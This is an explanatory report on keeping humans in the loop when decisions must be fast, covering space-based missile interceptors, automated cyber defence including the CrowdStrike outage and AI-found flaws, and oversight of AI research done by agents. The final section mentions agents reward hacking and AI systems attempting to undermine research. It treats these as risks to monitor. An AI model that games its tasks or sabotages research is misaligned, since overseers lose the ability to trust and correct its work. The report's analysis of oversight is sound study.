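Whether there is time for approval therefore depends partly on money. Using 2012 prices, the physicists estimated that 400 interceptors would cost $8 billion to $13 billion. At the same rate, allowing 30 seconds for a decision would add about $2 billion to $3 billion to the cost of a defence against one Hwasong-15, and $40 billion to $65 billion for one Hwasong-18. Launches have become much cheaper since 2012, and total costs might fall by a factor of ten or more. But the number of interceptors needed rises steeply with the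 delay. Waiting a full minute would reduce an interceptor's reach to about 160 km, so the defence would need roughly six times as many interceptors as with no delay.

An attacker can add another missile for about $20 million. To counter it, the defence needs hundreds or thousands more interceptors, so its designers can save a lot of money by leaving no time to decide whether to fire.

### Golden Dome

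President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States in January 2025. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) report in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that his executive order called for large numbers of space-based interceptors that could strike in the boost phase. They argue that Russia and China could easily get around these interceptors. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower purpose, defending against decapitation strikes and rogue attacks. A decapitation strike tries to kill a country's leaders, which is another reason not to depend on their approval.

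The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype interceptors, and wants to demonstrate them in orbit by 2028. The companies must pass four tests, the last of which is showing that the interceptors work with the rest of Golden Dome. All 12 companies had passed the first test by August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the interceptors are physically effective but the Pentagon will not decide whether to produce them until it knows they are affordable.

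Guetlein also wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to choose more automation as a battle speeds up. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) report him saying in September 2026 that command of the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. They support the programme, but point out that he did not explain who would decide that the threat had increased, or which shots the system would then take by itself. Officials do not appear to have said publicly who would authorise a shot from space.

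A year earlier, officials had also given no details of how AI would help control the firing of interceptors. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, which later won one of the prototype contracts, told Defense One (2025) that people could move from "in the loop" to on the loop and still oversee the firing. That oversight would be very limited for a boost-phase shot, because an operator who noticed a mistake would have two minutes at most to stop an interceptor on its way to a Hwasong-18, and could do so only if its designers had given it a way to abort.

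Guetlein's peacetime setting could also fail in a surprise attack. If the Pentagon buys only enough interceptors for immediate firing but then requires approval, none may be close enough to intercept the missiles in time. To avoid this, operators would have to increase the automation before the launch, based on intelligence or rising tension. An enemy who learned what prompts this change could provoke it or avoid provoking it.

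### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main American rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for defences against drones said the policy required a human to authorise an engagement, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

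Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. To qualify, a weapon must have an operator supervising it, target objects rather than people, and provide "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical (too fast for normal decisions) or saturating (too many at once). It may protect occupied sites, vehicles or ships.

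This exemption suits a Patriot battery or a ship's guns better than it suits Golden Dome. The 2012 version of the directive limited it to fixed defences of manned sites and defences carried on manned craft. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon can be far from the place it protects. That would help the case for exempting an interceptor in orbit, but the exemption is for local defence, and protecting most of a continent is hard to describe as local. If the exemption does not apply, the Pentagon can still use the weapon once the senior officials approve it, and the requirement for human judgement applies in both cases.

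Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A War on the Rocks article argues against describing people as in, on or out of the loop, because the phrases suggest constant human oversight that even ordinary weapons lack. Nobody supervises a bullet after firing it, but the terms are still useful for Golden Dome, because "human judgement" could describe both a setting that requires an operator to approve a shot and one that lets nobody stop it.

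### Judgement before the attack

If nobody can approve the shot in time, people have to decide beforehand when the system may fire. The National Research Council concluded that the local commander would need authority from the country's highest military command to fire as soon as sensors detected a threatening missile. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a land-based boost-phase weapon that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, would have worked this way. When the military expected combat, its crews would have operated under "Weapons Free" rules, which authorised them to fire without asking.

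People can settle three main things in advance. They can write rules for what counts as an attack, such as a minimum speed or a path towards the United States. They can define zones so that the system ignores launches from outside certain parts of North Korea, for example. They can also set readiness states that keep the interceptors locked in normal times and allow automatic fire only in a crisis. People can spend months discussing and testing all of these limits.

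The directive similarly requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. An interceptor chasing a Hwasong-18 has no time to receive instructions, so its default would have to be to stop.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend the approach of Israel's Home Front Command, which can send warnings within seconds of a radar detection with no human involved. Officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good model for warnings, where a mistake only sends people to a shelter for a while, but a mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket. Also, no defence has faced a real ICBM attack, so engineers would have to rely on tests and simulations.

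### A false alarm or a missed missile

In its first minute, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an ICBM, and in some cases the two are nearly the same machine. In 2020, Iran launched a satellite on a three-stage rocket that its engineers could probably turn into a long-range missile. Frederick Lamb, who helped lead both of the American Physical Society's studies, told SpaceWar that defenders might have to decide whether to shoot before they knew if a launch was "a space mission or a missile attack".

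A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the two costs. Let p be the probability that the launch is an attack, L the loss if the missile gets through, e the chance that the interceptor stops it, and F the cost of firing at a harmless rocket. Firing does more good than harm on average when p is greater than

F ÷ (F + e × L)

A single warhead could kill a million people, so L, the harm from a successful attack, is enormous. Suppose F, the harm from shooting down a harmless rocket, is a thousandth of L, and the interceptor works half the time. Then the defence should fire if the chance that the launch is an attack is above about 1 in 500. But shooting down a Russian or Chinese rocket might start a nuclear war. If that makes F as large as L, the defence should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 67%. Under these assumptions, it would be reckless to use a setting for Chinese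 launches that is reasonable for North Korean ones.

Harmless launches far outnumber attacks, as friendly flights did in Iraq. Space agencies and companies launch hundreds of rockets a year. If a system monitored 300 harmless launches a year and misidentified one in a thousand as an attack, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every three years. Limiting the system to a few launch sites would prevent most of these errors, although launches from those sites would be the hardest to judge.

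Even a correct decision to fire could have bad effects. Breaking the booster does not necessarily destroy the warhead, which might fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. An enemy could also launch cheap decoy rockets to draw interceptors out of position before the real attack. Other interceptors would take about 200 seconds to move into the gap.

Hesitating to fire can also get people killed. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. If the United States held fire during an ICBM's boost phase, it would still have a chance to hit the warhead during its 20 to 30 minutes in space, when people would have more time to decide. That makes holding fire less dangerous, but only if those later defences work. The American Physical Society thinks their capabilities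 are low and will probably stay low for 15 years.

### A five-second minimum

Some weapons are designed to act fast even though their targets would allow a delay. For these weapons, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the American policy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The number comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from an automated car. Drivers given less than about three seconds barely understand what is happening around them. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. In other research, soldiers became worse at identifying targets when information about positions was about ten seconds old, so a long delay has drawbacks too.

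The proposal would let commanders waive the five-second minimum, and it excludes defences against incoming weapons, so it would not apply to boost-phase interception. A five-second wait would be physically possible there, however. It would shorten an interceptor's reach by about 20 km, which a defence against one Hwasong-18 could make up for with roughly a tenth more interceptors. But five seconds is too short to learn much more about the launch.

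The proposed minimum may also be too short for the decisions the proposal does cover. A driver taking the wheel only has to see the road, but an officer approving a strike has to judge whether the computer has identified the target correctly. ARI cites the 2003 Tornado shootdown as a decision made in under ten seconds, but the missile crew probably had about a minute, around twelve times the proposed minimum, and still made the wrong choice.

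ARI acknowledges the main objection, that China or Russia could gain an advantage by building weapons that attack without a pause. Trading firms face the same problem when a rival buys faster equipment. The pause would do little harm against a target that will still be there in an hour, but it could matter in a fight between ships or aircraft. ARI replies that American forces already cope with slow networks and old data, and that commanders could waive the pause when necessary. Waivers would help in an emergency, but commanders under pressure might come to use them routinely, and the minimum pause would then achieve very little.

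### When approval becomes a formality

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue more broadly in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that keeping people in control of fast, AI-assisted targeting will fail because people will find ways to cope with the pace. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women cannot wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them, so they hide the extras in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor thinks they are doing well and speeds up the belt.

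Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to respond in three ways. They may approve recommendations in bundles and lose track of what each bundle contains, accept whatever the AI suggests, or change the settings without permission, for example by letting the machine handle more cases itself. Each response reduces the backlog but leaves the official account of human control unchanged. Because the parts of such a system depend closely on one another, one officer's small shortcut may also cause trouble elsewhere.

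Their most striking evidence comes from Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target, four times the minimum ARI proposes, and contributing nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another said there were always more targets, with 36,000 waiting. A minimum time for each decision does little if one person has to make dozens a day and nobody checks how carefully they make them.

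Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They suggest that a machine designed to protect people might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI that only supports decisions. The Lavender example is not enough to support these conclusions. It rests on two officers' accounts, and the problem it shows is the volume of targets. The user could have spent longer on each one if commanders had accepted fewer strikes. Commanders cannot gain time this way against a missile in its boost phase, so missile defense is a better argument for automatic fire than bombing a long list of people.

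### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to begin the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Most had wanted a legally binding agreement, but every decision required consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

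Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the next stage should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones countries can regulate instead. Missile defences may be among the easier cases, since they aim at objects and really do have little time to act. But a general exemption for urgent defence could also cover weapons that are fast only because their designers chose to make them so. The two years run until late 2028, by which time the Space Force hopes to have demonstrated its interceptors in orbit.

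## Automated response to cyberattacks

People who defend computer networks are also short of time, but most of their actions are easier to undo than firing a missile. If a program disconnects a suspicious laptop overnight and turns out to be wrong, someone can reconnect it in the morning. Organisations therefore let software respond to many attacks without human approval. The danger comes from scale, because one security company's software may run on millions of computers, and a mistake can reach all of them before anyone has looked at it.

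### From alert to action

A typical defence starts with a sensor, a small program on each computer that records events such as logins, file changes and programs starting. Other software scores how suspicious these events are by comparing them with patterns that attackers tend to leave and with what is normal for that computer and its user. A login from a new country might score low by itself, since people travel, but much higher if a minute later the same account starts downloading thousands of files.

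When the score passes a threshold, the software follows a list of responses that the security team wrote beforehand. It can isolate a machine by cutting it off from the network, usually leaving one link open so that staff can investigate and reconnect the machine. It can also block an internet address, disable a user's account or install a patch to fix faulty software.

The customer decides how much of this happens without approval. Security teams commonly let software block a known malicious file or address by itself, and many let it isolate an ordinary computer or disable an account if the score is high enough. The teams are at best on the loop for these actions, and at night they may not be. Patches usually wait for somebody to test and approve them, because a patch changes software the organisation depends on.

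Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose a company's computers record a million harmless events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each of these 100 false alarms, checking them all takes 25 hours, a full day's work for three people. If the software isolates a machine each time instead, up to 100 employees a day lose the use of their computers unnecessarily. A higher threshold would prevent most of these disruptions but let more real attacks through.

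### How fast attackers move

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the standard example of an attack too fast for people to stop. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. David Moore and other researchers found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, each minute of delay let the worm multiply more than 130-fold. Slammer reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. Its traffic clogged networks, put cash machines out of service and forced airlines to cancel flights, even though it had no instructions to steal or destroy anything.

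Administrators had a few minutes at most to contain the infection, though they could have prevented it by installing a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

Most intrusions are slower, because attackers have to find their way around an unfamiliar network. CrowdStrike, an American security company, measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to another one. It reported an average of 48 minutes for 2024 and 29 minutes for 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. The figures cover only intrusions CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells tools for responding quickly. If the figures are roughly right, a team that takes ten minutes to notice an alert, ten to understand it and ten to decide and isolate the machine would be a minute slower than the average attacker in 2025.

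AI could make skilled attacks cheaper as well as faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

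AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore can't show how long a defended company would have to respond. But at $50 an attempt, an attacker with a similar model could afford to attack many networks at once, and each network would need defenders on duty at the time.

In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a surge in newly discovered software flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven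 attacks*). This suggests that attackers are mostly exploiting known weaknesses sooner, before organisations fix them.

The time available for fixing security flaws has shrunk. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack on it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. It covers only flaws that somebody attacks, and attackers ignore most flaws. Still, the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

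Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An obvious reason is that attackers do not have to keep the network running. If their AI agent crashes a server, they can try another, but a defender's agent that crashes one has damaged the organisation it was supposed to protect.

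### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's security sensor, Falcon, crashed computers without any attack taking place. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it monitor everything on the computer and stop attacks early, but an error in the kernel can crash the machine.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested each new version of the sensor, tried it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters and only then released it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, contained patterns for recognising attackers' behaviour and was meant to keep up with new threats "at operational speed". CrowdStrike considered these updates data rather than code, checked them with an automatic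 validator and did not release them in stages. Customers who had stayed on an older sensor still received the new patterns immediately.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of pattern introduced that February. The type's definition listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because all the tests and early patterns accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new type passed a stress test in March, and by late April the company had released four patterns that worked.

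One of two patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in the twenty-first place. The validator approved it because the validator was also written to expect 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the missing twenty-first value, it read a part of memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The validator relied on the same mistaken definition as the pattern it was checking, so it was no more independent than the second Patriot battery that confirmed a false missile track in 2003.

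CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The average rate of failure was:

8,500,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 109,000 machines a minute

CrowdStrike's staff took 78 minutes to notice the fault, find its source and withdraw the update, which was fairly quick for people. Cutting that time to 20 minutes would still have left about 2.2 million machines broken, assuming they crashed at a constant rate. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million affected machines and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed.

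Withdrawing the file also did not fix machines that had already crashed, because they could not start up properly and download the correction. According to *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an anonymous engineering summary, technicians had to start each computer in a special mode, delete the bad file and restart it. Many machines had encrypted disks, and for each of these they also had to find the recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take over 2 million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

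The update did not need to go out so quickly. It was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike described it as part of regular operations. Delaying it for a trial of an hour or two would probably have reduced customers' protection very little. During an outbreak like Slammer, the same delay could have made an update useless, so a company that wants both speed and caution needs to know which updates are urgent.

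CrowdStrike soon corrected the sensor to stop it reading past the end of its list, and began testing each new pattern separately. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. The company began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages, with a wait at each stage, and let customers choose when and where to install it. Customers who delay these updates will be exposed to new attacks for longer.

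### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Automated defence also includes finding and repairing flaws before an attacker uses them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held a two-year contest to see whether AI could do this alone. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of those.

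DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task was any successful piece of work, such as proving that a flaw exists, and several teams could succeed at the same one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total spending as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched, though the seven competing teams duplicated a lot of work.

The planted flaws in the contest had known answers, but in a real project someone has to decide whether a report is correct and whether its patch will break anything else. In open-source projects, the maintainers do this, and many of them are volunteers. DARPA paid the finalists to continue their work on real projects, partly to see how they dealt with maintainers. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

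Anthropic has reported software flaws on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger as of 2 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported 4,866 more to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

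The number of findings is also growing much faster than the number of fixes. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and 11,813 findings, or about 215 findings a day. If checking each finding took an hour, Anthropic or the maintainers would need 27 people working eight hours a day, weekends included, before anyone wrote a patch. A company's code reviewers face the same kind of backlog when agents submit changes faster than people can read them.

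Most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. In October, Anthropic launched a service that maintainers can join to receive findings directly. VulnCheck says this shifts the work of checking the findings onto maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of its 34 published reports by November. They rejected 19 as not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. If each report took an hour, they spent about four hours per confirmed flaw.

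VulnCheck calls the results "a staggering failure", which goes too far. The firm itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's own data and found only part of it justified.

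By 30 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, 629 of them confirmed as patched (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). The number of confirmed patches had nearly tripled in four weeks, perhaps partly because earlier patches were recorded late, but about seven in eight flaws still had no confirmed patch.

Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These may have been easier to fix than flaws in other people's software, but the company could also decide what to change and pay its own staff to do it. The Linux kernel project, which many large companies support, patched over a thousand flaws in one month. Finding flaws with AI therefore doesn't have to create a backlog if someone provides enough people, or good enough automatic checks, to handle them.

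Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for the most serious flaws in January 2027. Researchers have more often allowed 90 days before they publish details. A shorter period could push companies to help the projects they rely on, but it could also expose a flaw to attackers before an overworked volunteer has had time to fix it. Withholding details doesn't guarantee safety either, because other people were finding many of the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to over 1,600 in under two months. So far the harm seems small, as attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced.

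### Going offline to gain time

In October 2026, thousands of organisations simultaneously had to deal with an urgent patch for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed some bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), the security company Calif worked out how to exploit them in 2026, with help from AI, and told the PHP Foundation. An attacker could potentially use the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, to take over a website's server without logging in.

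The foundation scheduled the patches for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but rumours of the flaws spread before then. Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The total passed 10,000 within 45 minutes of the announcement, 100,000 within two hours and a million by the following day.

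Many organisations could not test and install a patch that quickly, so they limited access to their sites. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the major sites affected. Other organisations considered partial measures, such as turning off some kinds of file upload, but one of PHP's developers said only the patch would solve the problem.

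Taking a site offline gives people more time to review the problem, because attackers cannot reach the server while its owners work on it. In this case people shut the site down by hand, as a default, and it worked even though no one knew how dangerous the flaws were. Banks cannot do this for long, because customers need their money, but an encyclopaedia can more easily restrict access for a few hours.

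Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said on 22 October that they had seen no successful attacks. Thomas Caspers of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass break-ins. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted.

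The low number of break-ins doesn't show whether closing sites was justified, because patching and closing sites reduced the number of targets. One security start-up told CNBC that it had built a working attack in less than a day. Closing a site for the few hours it took to install the patch was therefore reasonable. Closing for a week would be harder to justify, as would letting software shut down every service whenever it detected a similar warning.

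### Letting machines take reversible actions

A common proposal for saving time is to let machines take reversible actions alone and to reserve irreversible ones for people. The Cipher Brief article supports a distinction of this kind, arguing that a blanket requirement for a human in the loop treats patching an isolated computer like choosing whom to kill. Rules should also account for how far an action's effects can spread.

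The article's best example of approval without understanding is Microsoft's use of "digital escorts", which involved no AI. To keep foreigners away from sensitive government systems, Microsoft had engineers in China prepare changes and less skilled Americans, the escorts, carry them out, often without understanding them. An analyst who has to approve an AI's response in seconds may be in the same position, in which case the approval delays the response without making anyone safer.

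The proposal works well for one laptop. But whether an action is reversible depends on more than whether the software has a button to undo it:

| Action | How staff undo it | What they may be unable to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Work it should have done in the meantime |
| Block an address | Remove the block | Orders or messages that never arrived |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | A decision its owner could not make in time |
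| Install a patch | Remove it or restore a backup | Data changed since then, or a machine that no longer starts |

CrowdStrike's update was reversible in principle, and the company did replace the file, but the crash broke the connection that would have delivered the replacement. Security teams therefore have to test whether they can still undo an action after it has gone wrong. For instance, a program that disables administrators' accounts might lock out the people who are supposed to correct it.

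Mistakes also take longer to fix when they affect more computers. If software wrongly isolates one computer, a technician can reconnect it in five minutes. If it isolates 5,000, reconnecting them one at a time takes more than 400 hours of work. A preset limit could let the software isolate up to 20 computers an hour and require human approval for more. That limit would be too low to stop a worm as fast as Slammer, so the security team might set a higher one for malware that it has seen spreading by itself.

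Someone still has to review reversible actions afterwards. If software wrongly isolates a machine at 2 a.m. and nobody looks at it until 8, the mistake lasts six hours, even if reconnecting the machine takes seconds. As with the automated moderation that Susser described, people now do the slow work at the end of the process. The isolation could lapse automatically after half an hour, but then an intruder would only have to wait. Attackers can also trigger a defence deliberately, for example by making a harmless supplier look suspicious so that the software blocks it.

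People who hesitate may cause irreversible harm as well. Nobody can retrieve a stolen medical record once a criminal has copied it. A useful rule therefore compares both mistakes, as a missile defence has to before it fires at a rocket. If C is the harm from wrongly isolating a machine until someone reviews it, and H the extra harm from a real attack if the software waits for that review, the software should isolate the machine immediately when the probability of a real attack is greater than

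C ÷ (C + H)

If wrongly isolating a laptop would cost $50 and waiting for a human review would let a real attacker do $50,000 of damage, the software should isolate the laptop even when the chance of a real attack is only 0.1%. If the machine runs a factory and either mistake would cost $1 million, the software should isolate it only when the chance is above 50%. Having analysts on duty at night lowers both costs, because they can review an alert in minutes instead of hours. These figures are invented, and real teams would struggle to estimate them, but they show why the same alert can justify different responses on different machines.

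### Cutting off a hospital system

Staff can reconnect a hospital's record system in minutes, but if the outage lasts long enough to change a patient's treatment, they may not be able to reverse the effects. A doctor who cannot see that a patient has an allergy might prescribe the wrong drug, and a late blood result might delay an urgent operation.

How long that takes varies within the same building. The billing office could manage without its computers for a day. A ward might cope for half an hour with printed records, if someone has printed them and the nurses have practised using them. Even a minute without a heart monitor might be too long unless a nurse is at the bedside.

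Waiting for approval can do more harm than blocking a threat automatically. On 31 March 2021, antivirus software at Ireland's public health service detected attackers' tools on an infected computer, but the service had set the software to record threats without blocking them. On 14 May the attackers encrypted systems across the country, and the service switched off all of its IT. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled appointments, and the service did not finish restoring its servers until September, according to a review by the consulting firm PwC. Blocking the tools on the infected computer would have inconvenienced one user and might have stopped the attack six weeks before it reached patients.

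The reversible rule would have worked well in Ireland in March, when the problem was one office computer, but it would have been a poor guide to whether software should shut down a whole hospital in May. A hospital can prepare for both cases by having doctors and security staff review its equipment together and agree on which devices software may disconnect by itself, for how long, and whom it must call first. Software could block the internet connection of a system that patients' lives depend on while leaving the system's link to the ward in place.

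## AI research carried out by large teams of agents

AI companies give agents a growing share of their own research, including work on the next generation of models, even though nobody knows beforehand what an experiment will find. This makes research harder to plan for than software that disconnects hospital machines, because doctors and security staff know what each machine does and can agree in advance which ones the software may disconnect. Agents can also produce research faster than anyone can read it, and an uncaught mistake may end up in a model that then helps build its successor.

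*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes AI systems that revise their own outputs, adapt the software around them, train on data they generated and, increasingly, conduct AI research. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, according to Fortune (2026). The company also said it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors themselves.

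### Where people still decide

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The company then has to decide whether to act on what it has learned, for instance by changing how it trains its next model.

Agents can easily suggest ideas. In one early experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking an idea also means deciding how to use the company's computing power, and people still set the direction even in projects that agents otherwise run.

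Designing an experiment mostly involves writing code and collecting data, and agents now do much of this work. Google reported that AI generates half of its new code. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but someone has to watch a large training run for problems and adjust it along the way, often using rules of thumb. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this.

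During analysis, agents draw charts and look for patterns across many experiments, while researchers decide whether a result means what it appears to mean. People also make the decisions with the largest consequences, such as whether to start a major training run, release a model or, as OpenAI did in 2026, pause training.

Companies publish little about how they make these decisions, so outsiders know only part of the process. Human approval at the last stage may also provide less oversight than it seems to. A manager who approves a training run after reading an agent's analysis of an agent's experiment is in much the same position as the Patriot crews whose screens showed only the computer's conclusions.

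### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues hold that people oversee research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking results for errors. On this view, someone who can stop the agents but doesn't know what they are doing provides little oversight.

The framework has three quantities. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research needs. *Oversight capacity* is how much the company could provide with its staff, expertise and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is how much it actually provides, which may be less than it could, because review costs money or because people neglect it. Then:

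oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Suppose a week of agents' work needs 1,000 hours of review, and the company's researchers have 600 hours available but spend only 400 of them reviewing. That leaves 600 hours of review undone. Better management could supply 200 of those hours, but the other 400 would require more people or better tools. Better management could also have closed the gap at Knight Capital, which had enough staff to read its 97 unread emails but had not asked anyone to do it. Hours are only a rough measure of oversight, because an extra hour from somebody who no longer understands the code may add nothing.

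Automation could narrow the gap between how much work agents produce and how much people can oversee. It produces logs and frees researchers' time, and it could speed up the development of tools that check AI's work better or more cheaply than people do. Agents may also eventually make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the need for oversight.

The gap in human oversight could also widen in other ways. Agents' results may depend on unfamiliar mathematics. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work, like the plant operators Bainbridge described. Agents may also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose. If progress speeds up, each decision to train a model could bring a larger jump in what AI can do, so more would depend on getting it right. And if a handful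 of people direct all the agents, society loses the check that a large research staff provides.

Better agents can make errors less often but produce so much more work that the total number of errors rises. If their error rate falls from 4% to 1% while their output grows tenfold, they make 2.5 times as many errors.

To find out which effects are winning, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Several of them bear directly on oversight:

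| Measure | Sign that the gap may be widening |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Fewer hours go to checking agents' work |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Staff numbers fall while agents' output grows |
| What agents may do without approval | The list gets longer or includes weightier actions |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People rely on agents more and question them less |
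| Defects found later in agents' work | The defect rate rises |
| Attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Incidents become more common or more serious |

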